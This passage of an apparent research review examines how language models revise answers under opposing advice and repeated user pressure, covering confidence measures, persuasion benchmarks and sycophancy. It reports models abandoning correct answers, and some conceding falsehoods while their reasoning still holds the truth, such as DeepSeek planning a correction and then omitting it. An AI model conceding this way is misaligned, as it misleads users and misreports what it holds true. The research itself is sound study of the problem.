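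In everyday use, a model can see its earlier answer, which raises its confidence in that answer, while overweighting opposing advice lowers it. These effects almost cancelled out in the larger Gemma model, whose confidence in its first answer after opposing advice was on average within one percentage point of the Bayesian value. The smaller Gemma was about 9 points too confident, and GPT-4o was 25 points underconfident. A model can therefore look well calibrated in conversation because two errors offset each other, and correcting only one of them could make its revisions worse.

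When GPT-4o received no advice, seeing its own answer cut its switching rate from 35.2% to 0.7%, but when the adviser disagreed, seeing the answer made almost no difference. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since GPT-4o was so sensitive to opposition that it switched most of the time whether or not it could see its answer.

All these models are now old, and the detailed threshold and control experiments used only the 12-billion-parameter model. The advice was also artificial. Real users seldom come with a stated accuracy, and they often give reasons or repeat an objection over several turns, whereas this adviser gave a single answer letter once. Only o1-preview reasoned before answering. Reasoning first might have helped the other models notice that they should ignore an adviser no more accurate than chance.

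The latitude questions cannot test the effect of fact frequency, because Kumaran and colleagues did not measure how often each city appears in training text. The model may never have learned the latitudes of many small towns. It could still choose 16.8 for Ban Pa Sak by recognising the name as Thai and knowing that Thailand does not reach as far north as 25.3. Its confidence would then depend on an inference from better-known facts and on how far apart the two options are. Another model might recall the same latitude directly and be equally confident. Researchers could use this design to compare well-known and obscure cities at matched confidence, and so test whether a recalled answer is harder to change than an inferred one.

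### Whether confidence drives the behaviour

A correlation between confidence and switching doesn't show that the model uses its confidence to decide whether to switch, because some other property of the question, such as its difficulty, might affect both. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* addresses this problem for a related choice, whether to answer a question or abstain.

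The experiment first measured confidence on 1,000 four-option factual questions, then repeated them with abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it abstained on, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, topic or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia.

The researchers then changed the internal state of Gemma 3 27B directly, which was possible because its weights are public. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations over 25 questions where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and subtracted the average over 25 questions where its preference was weak. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference did not just separate right answers from wrong ones. They added a small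 multiple of this difference to the activations on new questions, a method called steering.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. When the model became more willing to answer, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, as one would expect if it was attempting questions it would otherwise have avoided.

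A statistical analysis attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how the model turned a given level of confidence into a decision. But these figures depend on defining confidence as the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the "abstain" option. The researchers used this gap to build the steering direction, then used changes in it to explain the result. Since the model picks the most probable option, the gap is nearly the same thing as the decision. The direction might therefore represent reluctance to choose "abstain" as much as belief that the answer is right.

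Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, avoided much of this difficulty by measuring confidence before giving the model any indication that it could abstain. Eight models, four of which reasoned in writing first, answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know".

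Kumaran used AUROC to compare how well confidence predicted this choice with how well it predicted whether the answer was right. Self-reported confidence predicted the choice better than correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probability predicted both about equally well in the four models that did not reason first.

Such a gap could arise even if self-reported confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model abstained whenever its estimate fell below 60%, the estimate would predict abstention perfectly but would still sometimes be wrong about the answer. Kumaran therefore removed the part of self-reported confidence that token probability could predict. In models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This suggests that self-reported confidence partly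 reflects a tendency to commit to an answer that has little to do with the evidence for it. The argument assumes that token probability captures most of the model's information about its own accuracy, which is less plausible for reasoning models because their uncertainty is spread over a long written chain of reasoning.

Kumaran could detect this readiness in Gemma 4 31B's activations just after the model answered. A simple classifier trained on them predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with about 0.66 for correctness. Steering the model towards low self-reported confidence, along a direction chosen not to overlap with token probability, made it abstain more. Steering it the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because it already seldom abstained.

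These results make self-reported confidence harder to interpret in studies of belief revision. If a model that reports 95% confidence is partly expressing readiness to stand by its answer, its report may predict whether it will resist a challenge without measuring how much evidence it has. Token probability would then be the better measure for testing whether well-supported beliefs resist revision, at least in models that answer without reasoning. Neither steering experiment gave the models opposing advice, so it remains untested whether raising a model's internal confidence would also make it keep an answer that someone disputes.

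## Which correct answers survive repeated challenge

A model that keeps its answer after one objection, such as the adviser's in the latitude experiments, may still give it up if the user keeps arguing. The constant-shift model predicts this if every objection has some effect, because small effects add up.

### Four rounds of persuasion

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested how soon six models released in 2024 change their answers. It used 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech, all of which GPT-4o had answered with at least 95% confidence. GPT-4o also wrote the arguments for the wrong answer, which relied on repetition, logic, credible sources or emotion.

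After each of four rounds, the researchers asked for just a yes or no in a separate prompt and left that exchange out of the conversation. This catches cases where a model rejects an argument in its reply but still changes its answer. The scores in the table are 100 minus the percentage of answers that went from right to wrong within the four rounds.

| Model | General facts | Medical research | Hate speech |
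|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

The smallest model gave up nearly all its answers, and 82.5% of its changes came in the first round. But larger models were not reliably more robust. The larger Qwen model was about as robust as the smaller one on general facts and much less robust on the other two sets.

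Huang and colleagues also presented the persuader as a supervisor or as a member of the model's own group, made the arguments more polite, or added statistics. In other tests, they told the model that it had low self-esteem or a particular level of confirmation bias. None of these changes weakened every model. The low self-esteem prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's score by 19 points on average, but presenting the persuader as a supervisor raised Mistral's score on general facts from 8.9 to 27.4.

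In a second run, the models rated their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer. Answers that survived kept high ratings throughout. Those that eventually changed began with an average rating of 4.2, which fell from round to round until the model switched. A lower initial rating predicted an earlier switch. This is roughly what one would expect if each argument lowers the log-odds a little further.

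A falling rating could therefore warn that a model is about to change its answer, but asking for the rating also affected the outcome. Asking lowered robustness in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. The smaller Qwen model's robustness score on hate speech fell from 61.1 to 4.9, but Mistral's score on general facts rose by 36 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that stating a confidence level may bring out uncertainty that would otherwise have had no effect, or that the extra task may make it harder for the model to keep its answer.

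A model's resistance to persuasion can also change without new facts. On questions chosen because models had yielded to persuasion on them, telling GPT-4o-mini to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments raised its score from 60.1 to 95.0. Training on 400 such cases raised it to 98.6. The same kind of training barely affected Llama 3.3 70B, whose score went from 13.1 to 13.7. Every persuader in these tests argued for a falsehood, so a high score could mean that a model weighs arguments well or that it ignores them all.

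### Up to 25 turns of disagreement

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in much longer conversations. Half of its 200 opening questions assumed a false claim, for example that traffic lights detect cars by weighing them. The other half asked for advice that assumed a stereotype was true. Another language model played a user who was sure of the false claim, never conceded and had to give a new argument at every turn. It read each reply before choosing from 24 tactics, and continued for up to 25 turns.

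A language model also judged the replies. It recorded a collapse only if the tested model asserted the false claim or stereotype as a general truth in its own voice. A human checked 100 of these verdicts and agreed with 88. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, judged the replies, and was one of the tested models, which may have biased its own result.

Tang and colleagues count a question as a collapse at turn 1 if the model never gave the correct answer. The table excludes those questions, so it shows the share of initially correct answers that each commercial model abandoned.

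| Model | False claims, by turn 5 | False claims, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 91% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 73% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23% | 64% | 0% | 20% |

Excluding questions a model cannot answer matters more for small models. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct had a published collapse rate of 57% on false claims by turn 5, higher than any of the commercial models. But it could not answer 37 of the 100 questions in the first place. It abandoned 32% of its correct answers by turn 5, a smaller share than three of the four commercial models did. The questions it could answer were probably easier, so the lower rate doesn't show that it is more resistant, but a lack of knowledge can easily be mistaken for a lack of resistance.

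A cumulative collapse rate can only rise as a conversation gets longer, so the share of surviving answers lost in each further stretch of disagreement is more informative. Claude still held its position on 58 of the false-claim questions after turn 5. It gave way on 20 of these (34%) by turn 10, 8 of the remaining 38 (21%) by turn 15, and 2 of the remaining 30 (7%) by turn 20. Gemini gave way on 42 of its 49 surviving questions between turns 6 and 10.

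If every objection lowered an answer's log-odds by the same amount, enough objections would change any answer. Claude's results suggest that it gave up the easily changed answers first and that later objections had little effect on the rest. The simulated user may also have run out of good arguments.

The kind of pressure made a large difference. When Tang and colleagues replaced the adaptive user with a fixed script, DeepSeek's published collapse rate on false claims at turn 5 fell from 50% to 20%. The judge also scored how firmly each reply held the correct position, and this score fell after 44.3% of emotional appeals, 21.6% of plain objections and 20.0% of fallacious appeals to logic. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

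For four models, Tang and colleagues could also read the reasoning that came before a reply. When the models collapsed on false claims, their reasoning still contained the correct position in 83% of cases for Gemini and DeepSeek, 65% for Olmo 3 Think and 50% for Claude. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. In such cases, the pressure changed the model's reply but did not remove its knowledge of the fact.

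All four commercial models resisted stereotypes better than false claims. Tang and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which penalises models for endorsing stereotypes but doesn't teach them to defend a fact against a persistent user. If they are right, a model can resist for reasons unrelated to its confidence or how often a fact appeared in its training data. The comparison is uncertain because the strict definition of collapse can miss cases where a model partly gives in. One model advised a traveller to act as if everyone in a country were a thief, and the judge did not count this as a collapse because the model never asserted the stereotype.

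Models also abandon correct answers about well-known science. UNESCO and University College London presented a report on AI and climate information at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), they tested up to 33 leading models in 13 languages, and the best ones often abandoned established facts as soon as a user disagreed. Models had answered 90% of the neutral questions correctly, according to Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026). Climate change is widely covered, so frequent coverage doesn't seem to be enough to protect an answer. But much of that coverage repeats false claims, and contradictory training text may leave a model less certain than the number of mentions would suggest.

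### Thirty correct answers out of thirty

A model can abandon a correct answer when challenged, even if its consistency suggests high confidence. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 of its samples. When they told the model that several other AI agents had all given the same wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, when asked for the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, the model always answered Marcelo Viana without that information, but switched to Jacob Palis after reading that six other agents had named Palis.

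Giving in to a unanimous group can be rational. If there were two options and each agent were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, each agent that disagreed with the model would lower the log-odds of its answer by 1.4. Six would lower them by 8.3, enough to overturn an answer held with 99.9% probability. A model should resist a unanimous group only if it has reason to think that the members are unreliable or share the same error.

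Thirty samples also can't distinguish between high and very high confidence. An answer with a 95% chance of being right in each sample has about a one in five chance of being right in all 30, while an answer with a 99.99% chance will almost always be right in all 30. Their log-odds are 2.9 and 9.2, so a push that lowers both by 4 would overturn the first answer and leave the second above 99%. Some of the differences in resistance among these 995 answers could therefore be due to differences in confidence that the test couldn't detect.

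Xu and colleagues propose another explanation, that a robust belief is one that fits with the model's other answers. They wrote about eight related questions for each of 2,000 facts and calculated

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p is the share of samples in which the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same shares for the m related questions. Suppose a model always names Warsaw as Poland's capital and is always right about two related facts, but is right only 20% of the time about whether the Polish parliament meets there. Its score is the cube root of 0.2, or 0.58, even though its answer to the main question never varies.

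One model consistently named Queen Emma as the co-founder of a hospital in Hawaii, but answered no when asked whether Emma is remembered as the founder of one. It then changed its answer from Emma to Queen Victoria when the only added information was that Victoria had ruled the United Kingdom.

The score did predict resistance among answers that looked equally certain. Xu and colleagues compared the top 35% of these answers by score with the bottom 35%. In three models that did not reason first, one piece of interference from other agents lowered accuracy by 16–19% in the high group and 26–29% in the low group. In a reasoning model, accuracy fell by 11% in the high group and 23% in the low group. Asking models to reconsider their answer reduced these losses in nearly every test, but asking them to reason step by step had mixed effects.

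The first result, 33.8%, may overstate how fragile these answers are. In the main experiment, Qwen3-30B was still 81% accurate in the high group and 62% accurate in the low group when all the other agents were wrong. The prompt wording or the choice of questions could explain the difference. Accuracy also improved markedly when a single other agent gave the right answer. The psychologist Solomon Asch found a similar effect in people who faced an otherwise unanimous group.

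Training can make a model better at resisting interference with little change in how well it recalls facts. Xu and colleagues taught a model 100 facts it had not known. They trained one version on many paraphrases and gave another further training to produce the same answer whatever text came before the question. Without interference, the two versions answered 92.4% and 93.0% of the questions correctly. With interference, their average accuracy was 30.9% and 60.6%. This doesn't confirm that related knowledge protects a fact, because the second method directly rewards ignoring the context. A model trained that way might also ignore a valid correction.

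### Familiar fiction and invented names

A model can also withdraw a correct answer when nobody has argued against it. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models a list of 100 statements followed by a true one, such as that Surat is in India, and asked whether the last statement was true, false or neither. Some lists contained claims from fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom, home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used computer-generated names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." The models had probably encountered the fictional places in training but not the generated ones.

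The retraction rate is the share of true statements that a model called true without the list but not with it. For cities, the median rate was 0.27 with fictional statements and just over 0.5 with generated ones. For word definitions, it was 0.34 with fictional statements and between 0.49 and 0.67 with generated ones, depending on how the researchers built the names. The difference was less clear for medical facts.

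*Familiarity* here describes the statements in the list, not the fact being tested, so the result doesn't show that models are less likely to retract facts mentioned more often in training. A list of meaningless claims may lead a model to assume that the questions are about an invented world, or that "neither" is the expected answer. An answer of "neither" counted as a retraction, even though it is much weaker than calling the statement false.

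A separate test used a classifier trained to recognise true statements from a model's activations. After the researchers retrained it with the fictional or generated statements labelled as true, it rejected fewer than 8% of the true statements it had previously accepted. This low rate suggests that the models represent real facts differently from both kinds of made-up statement. But the retraining changed the classifier, not the text the model read, so the test can't show what happened inside the model when it retracted a fact in conversation.

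The retracted facts provide weak evidence about frequency. In 15 of the 21 models, one recurring group of these facts involved rare or obscure concepts, such as ptomaine, an old name for substances in decaying matter. Another language model suggested the groupings, and the researchers had no counts of how often the concepts appeared in the training data.

### Stability among a model's other beliefs

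*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) develops a measure from the work of the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. On Leitgeb's account, a stable belief stays probable when the believer supposes any other claim they don't already reject. For example, a model may give the same probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway". If it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is less stable than its belief about Paris.

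To measure this, the researchers trained a classifier on a model's activations to estimate the probability that the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. The statements it classes as true are the model's beliefs. For each belief B, they took every other statement x that the model did not class as false and gave the model the sentence "Given x, B." They then calculated

stability of B = share of statements x for which P(B given x) > t

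where t is the lowest probability of any statement that the classifier counts as a belief. A stability of 0.9 means that the belief stays above this threshold for 90% of the other statements.

Researchers tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and averaged the stability of each model's beliefs in each subject area. The median of these averages was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical facts. A second way of estimating the probabilities pushed most scores towards 1, so these levels depend on the method, but the ranking of beliefs by stability was more consistent.

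Many of the statements x have no bearing on B. For instance, the fact that Surat is in India is no reason to doubt that Oslo is in Norway. When such a statement lowers a belief's probability, the drop seems to come from distraction rather than a reasonable inference. Distraction may still matter in long conversations, which contain plenty of irrelevant text.

A belief's probability alone predicted 39–47% of the variation in its stability, depending on the subject area. The same statements tended to be unusually stable or unstable for their probability across different models, so much of the remaining variation was not random noise. The models may share this pattern because they learned from similar text, or because some of the test statements are ambiguous.

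The researchers then tested whether stability predicts resistance to a user's challenges. They paired beliefs that had nearly the same probability but different stability, and challenged each one three times. For each belief, they averaged how far the probability of the model's first answer moved at each challenge. This probability moved more on average for the less stable belief in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject area.

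The effect was small, with a median difference of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medical facts and 0.022 for definitions, or about one to three percentage points of movement per challenge. The 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations and was entirely negative in one. The measure counts movement towards the original answer, so a belief that gains support under challenge looks as unstable as one that loses it.

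### What familiarity and confidence each explain

The evidence for an effect of confidence is more direct than the evidence for frequency. Huang and colleagues found that answers with lower initial confidence ratings changed sooner, and the probability of a belief predicts a good part of its graded stability. But confidence leaves much unexplained. The matched pairs differed slightly in how far they moved, even though their probabilities were nearly equal, and the answers that Qwen3-30B gave 30 times out of 30 differed considerably in how well they survived challenge. A finer measure of confidence, such as token probability, might explain some of that second difference.

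The evidence for familiarity is mostly indirect. Xu and colleagues had another language model rate how well known each fact was on a scale from 1 to 10. The median was about 7 for facts with high consistency across related questions and about 4 for those with low consistency. Familiar facts may last longer under challenge because the model has learned more about the same subject, so a false claim conflicts with many of its other answers. But the low-consistency facts were also rated as more difficult, and difficulty could weaken an answer in other ways.

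Medical facts were less stable than city locations on the graded measure, and five of the six models that Huang and colleagues tested changed their answers under challenge most often on medical questions. Specialised facts probably appear less often in training text, which would fit an effect of frequency. But medical claims also tend to have more exceptions than claims about where a city is, so an objection may give a model good reason to reconsider whether a drug treats a disease.

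None of these experiments measured how often the tested facts appeared in training, so none could compare frequent and rare facts that a model holds with equal confidence. Researchers could make this comparison with OLMo 2, which Xu and colleagues tested, because its training data are public.

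## When giving way to a user is sycophancy, and when it is dishonesty

Tests that repeatedly challenge a model's answers record when it abandons a correct one, but usually not why. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) describes one evaluation that counts any change from a model's first answer as sycophancy. That definition is too broad, because a user's opinion is often evidence. Sycophancy and dishonesty can each occur without the other. A model is sycophantic when it gives the user's opinion more weight than the evidence for it warrants, and dishonest when it asserts something that it still represents as false.

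### Three routes to the same reply

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Poland, the model answers Warsaw, the user says it is Kraków, and the model then agrees. The user may have persuaded the model, so that it rates Kraków as more probable when the claim is in the prompt. The model may be conceding, saying Kraków while still representing Warsaw as right. Or it may be treating the claim as an instruction, as it should if the user is writing a novel in which Kraków is the capital.

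A persuaded model may be badly wrong, but its reply matches what it represents as true. A model that concedes without being persuaded misreports what it represents as true. A model that answers as if the user's claim were true, just for the conversation, misleads only users who wanted the real answer, and it can avoid this by stating what it is assuming.

Asking the question again in a new conversation can't show whether the user persuaded the model or the model only conceded. It will probably answer Warsaw either way, since the user's claim is gone and the weights have not changed. A better test keeps the claim in the prompt and looks for other signs of what the model represents as true. One such sign is its written reasoning, which in SPINE often still contained the correct position when a model gave way.

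Another sign is how likely the model rates its new answer to be true. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) had a user challenge Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions and suggest a plausible wrong answer to each. Tran also measured the probability the model gave that its current answer was true. When the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, this probability fell by 0.85 on average, so it averaged at most 0.15 for the new answers. That looks like concession, although the disagreement in the conversation may have lowered the rating. GPT-4 seems to behave differently. In *PARROT* (2025), its confidence in the user's false answer rose by 0.69 while its confidence in the right one fell by 0.51, which looks more like persuasion.

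Studies of models' internal workings also give mixed evidence on whether a model that gives way is concealing a correct answer. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Wang and colleagues (2025) traced agreement with a user's false opinion to late layers, where the model overrides facts it has learned, which suggests that it is conceding. But *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) finds that the opinion enters several layers before the model retrieves an answer and biases the retrieval, so the model may never produce an intact correct answer to conceal. It also finds that the mechanism can vary with the form of the user's influence, so both results may be right.

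The distinction between sycophancy and dishonesty matters for research on lying. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) builds a dataset of "sycophantic lying" from science and mathematics questions. It records a model's answer, then adds a user who claims expertise, such as a Berkeley doctorate in mathematics, and prefers a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the paper counts the reply as a lie. But a mathematician's opinion is good evidence on a mathematical question, so some of these replies may be honest changes of answer.

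Polite wording is also a poor sign of whether a model has given way. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies to a challenge with a concession such as "You're right" but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers.

Models can also misread what a user is asking for. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* tested nine models on 18 ways of expressing a belief. When asked to confirm what a user believed, the models often checked whether the belief was true instead. Telling them not to fact-check raised their accuracy on false beliefs from 51% to 88%. A model that plays along with a user who wanted the truth makes the opposite mistake, but it has also misread the request.

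### Approval-seeking or overweighted evidence

The older account of sycophancy is that models learn to give replies that win approval. People, and the reward models that predict their preferences, give higher ratings to replies that affirm the user, so training rewards agreement even when the user is wrong.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) proposes a different account for factual questions, in which models revise their answers using whatever information the prompt contains. This is usually helpful, but it leads to sycophancy when models give a user's unsupported assertion too much weight.

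Both accounts can be partly true, since training on ratings might lead models to give users' claims too much weight. But the accounts predict different behavior. If models are seeking approval, their deference should depend on whether the claim comes from the user and whether the user will read the reply. If they are overweighting information, other sources should sway them too, and more reliable sources should sway them more.

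Human ratings are unlikely to be the only reason models give way to users. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, found that most pretrained models followed false statements in the prompt more often than their instruction-tuned versions did. De Marez and colleagues also found more flips in pretrained models. These models were not trained on human ratings, although they may only be continuing the text in the prompt.

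### Changing the source and hiding the reply

Shapira and colleagues tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. To each question that a model answered correctly, they added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another language model rated most plausible. They then varied the source of the endorsement.

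The models followed false claims from every kind of source. A claim that the user introduced with "I believe the answer is" had more effect than the same claim from an unnamed friend, but much less than one from a credible source such as a professor or a textbook. The models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and 90%. By contrast, the small Gemma model that Guo and colleagues tested hardly responded to stated accuracy. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's answer more often than the user's.

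Answers returned by a lookup tool were especially influential, but most models were swayed nearly as much by a user who said a tool had returned the answer. The models were responding to how well supported the claim sounded, which a user can easily fake.

To test for approval-seeking more directly, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the reply and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both cases, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted answers by a similar amount in each case.

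The models might have ignored these instructions, so the researchers quizzed them on who would receive the reply. They also had the models choose between two options, one of which earned points only if the user received the reply. These checks showed that the models knew who the audience was and used that information when points were at stake.

The result is evidence against the idea that models defer to please whoever is reading, but weaker evidence against the idea that they defer out of habit. A model that earned high ratings for agreeing with users might keep agreeing whenever a prompt contains a user's opinion, even if the user will never see the reply. The test therefore can't rule out concession, because a model that concedes out of habit would give the grader the same false answer.

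The updating account does not easily explain another of their results. Statements such as "I'd be pleased if you said B" contain no evidence about the answer. Yet Llama-3.1-8B gave way to them on 57.7% of questions, compared with 57.4% for ordinary statements of belief or doubt, and Qwen2.5-7B on 73.6%, compared with 51.3%. The models may have been seeking approval, or they may have taken the wish as an instruction. The second explanation fits Llama well, because a system prompt telling it to consider whether the user's claims were correct cut its rate to 4.3%. The same prompt left Qwen's rate at 41.8%.

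### Models that resist good advice too

A low sycophancy score may only mean that a model seldom changes its answers. Shapira and colleagues expanded their test so that half the questions were ones the model had got wrong, each paired with a suggestion of the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%.

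Opus therefore resisted users better, but it also rejected most suggestions from experts, textbooks and tools. A more credible source raised adoption of suggestions by 20 percentage points in Sonnet but only 6 in Opus. These averages combine true and false suggestions, so the 21% is not an error rate.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that such differences between models may reflect how strongly each holds its first answer. Under the constant-shift model, a language model that held its first answers more firmly than another would follow both users and experts less often, even if the two gave each source the same weight.

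The researchers therefore compared each model before and after applying measures against sycophancy. They used two system prompts that mentioned only the user and, for two open models, also steered the activations. As a model adopted fewer of the user's suggestions, it also adopted fewer from credible sources. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones.

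This comparison removes differences between models, but it holds confidence constant only if the measures don't change the models' first answers. One of the prompts cut Llama's accuracy on MMLU from 57.0% to 35.9%, so it changed more than how much weight the model gave to users.

### Removing 1,000 weights

For a more precise intervention, Shapira and colleagues looked for the weights that support sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples per model in which it gave way to a user, and estimated how much removing each weight w would change the loss ℓ on those replies:

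predicted change = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

A higher loss means a less probable reply, so removing the weights with large positive scores should reduce sycophancy the most. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest, about one weight in ten million, to zero.

Llama's rate of giving way fell from 57.4% to 37.5% on new questions with the same kinds of pressure. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location left the rate at 57.4%. Performance on most unrelated tasks barely changed.

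The models also became less responsive to credible sources and correct suggestions, although none of the examples used to choose the weights included either. The table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported.

| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| False, from a reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
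| True, from the user | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| True, from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the intervention reduced the effect of a reliable correction by 53% and the effect of a user's false claim by only 35%. It worked better in Qwen, where the reductions were 25% and 42%.

The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. About 39% of the weights chosen for Llama, and 30% for Qwen, had also been chosen from sycophancy examples. Weights chosen for recalling trivia overlapped by 1% or less. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave overlaps of about 85% and 70%, so the two behaviours share many, but not all, of the same weights.

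Removing the weights had no consistent effect on flattering feedback or on agreement with users' moral and personal views. The updating account therefore covers only factual sycophancy, and approval may still explain the flattery and the agreement with users' views.

### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Training against sycophancy can have the same side effect. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to keep correct answers under pressure. They measured how often a model dropped a right answer when a user suggested a wrong one, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after reading a relevant reference note. On a set of fact-checking questions, the trained Llama-3.1-8B gave way 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers after reading the notes 53.7 points less often.

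The trade-off is common in these experiments but not universal. On PopQA, the same training made that model give way 41.9 points less often and correct itself 9.6 points more often. Training on both goals at once also improved both in many cases, though it failed on at least one of the four question sets for every model.

Some of it may come from cutting the model's reply short. Lee challenged small models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", which contains no new information, and varied how much they could write before their final answer. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%.

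If a model's initial accuracy is a, it corrects a share c of its wrong answers and it abandons a share k of its right ones, a challenge changes its accuracy by

(1 − a)c − ak

The challenge therefore raises accuracy whenever initial accuracy, a, is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this threshold is 76%. Its initial accuracy was 66%, and the challenge raised it by 5.7 points.

Lee also trained a classifier on the model's activations to predict which wrong answers it would correct. With short replies, the classifier also helped to predict which right answers the model would abandon, so a single tendency to change answers may explain both. With long replies, it added nothing to what the model's confidence already predicted. Shapira and colleagues asked for only an option letter, so their tests may overstate how closely the two behaviours are linked. But Lee tested only models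 with at most 8 billion parameters, and challenged them without naming an answer or citing a source.

Longer replies probably help less when the model has to recall a fact. Tran studied 81 wrong trivia answers that Qwen2.5-7B had kept when asked again. Repeating the question several more times fixed two and starting a new conversation fixed none, while naming the right answer fixed 75–95%. Lee's multiple-choice questions always included the right answer among the options, and a model can work out many of them by reasoning, but reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a composer's name.

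### Measuring the user's share of the shift

*BASIL* tries to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating without needing to know the right answer. It covers moral judgements, cultural norms and forecasts of how a conversation will end. The model first outputs three probabilities: that an outcome X will occur, that some evidence E would appear if X were true, and that E would appear if X were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should assign to X after seeing E.

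The researchers compare this with the probability the model states. They then repeat the question, adding either that a named third party expects X or that the user does. The third party serves as a control, so only the extra shift when the user expects X counts as sycophancy.

The results partly support each account of sycophancy. In GPT-4o-mini, a user's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.40 and a third party's opinion alone raised them by 0.32, so most of the shift did not depend on the opinion being the user's. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the user's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.55, while the third party's slightly lowered them.

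Social pressure sometimes brought a model closer to the rational answer. Suppose the evidence should raise a probability from 50% to 80%, but a model raises it only to 65%. If the user's opinion then pushes it to 75%, the error shrinks from 15 points to 5, although the model has not weighed the evidence any better. In GPT-4o-mini, pressure reduced the error where the model had moved too little and increased it by about as much where the model had moved too far. This pattern partly follows from arithmetic, since a push toward the rational answer reduces the error unless it overshoots.

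The target also doesn't count the user's opinion as evidence, so a model that sensibly gives some weight to an informed user's opinion will look less rational on this measure.

Training can reduce the extra influence a user has on a model without making the model ignore opinions. *BASIL* trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on the model's own most Bayesian answers. The shift for a third party rose from about zero to 0.66, and the extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, so the trained model treated users much like anyone else.

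### How the user phrases it

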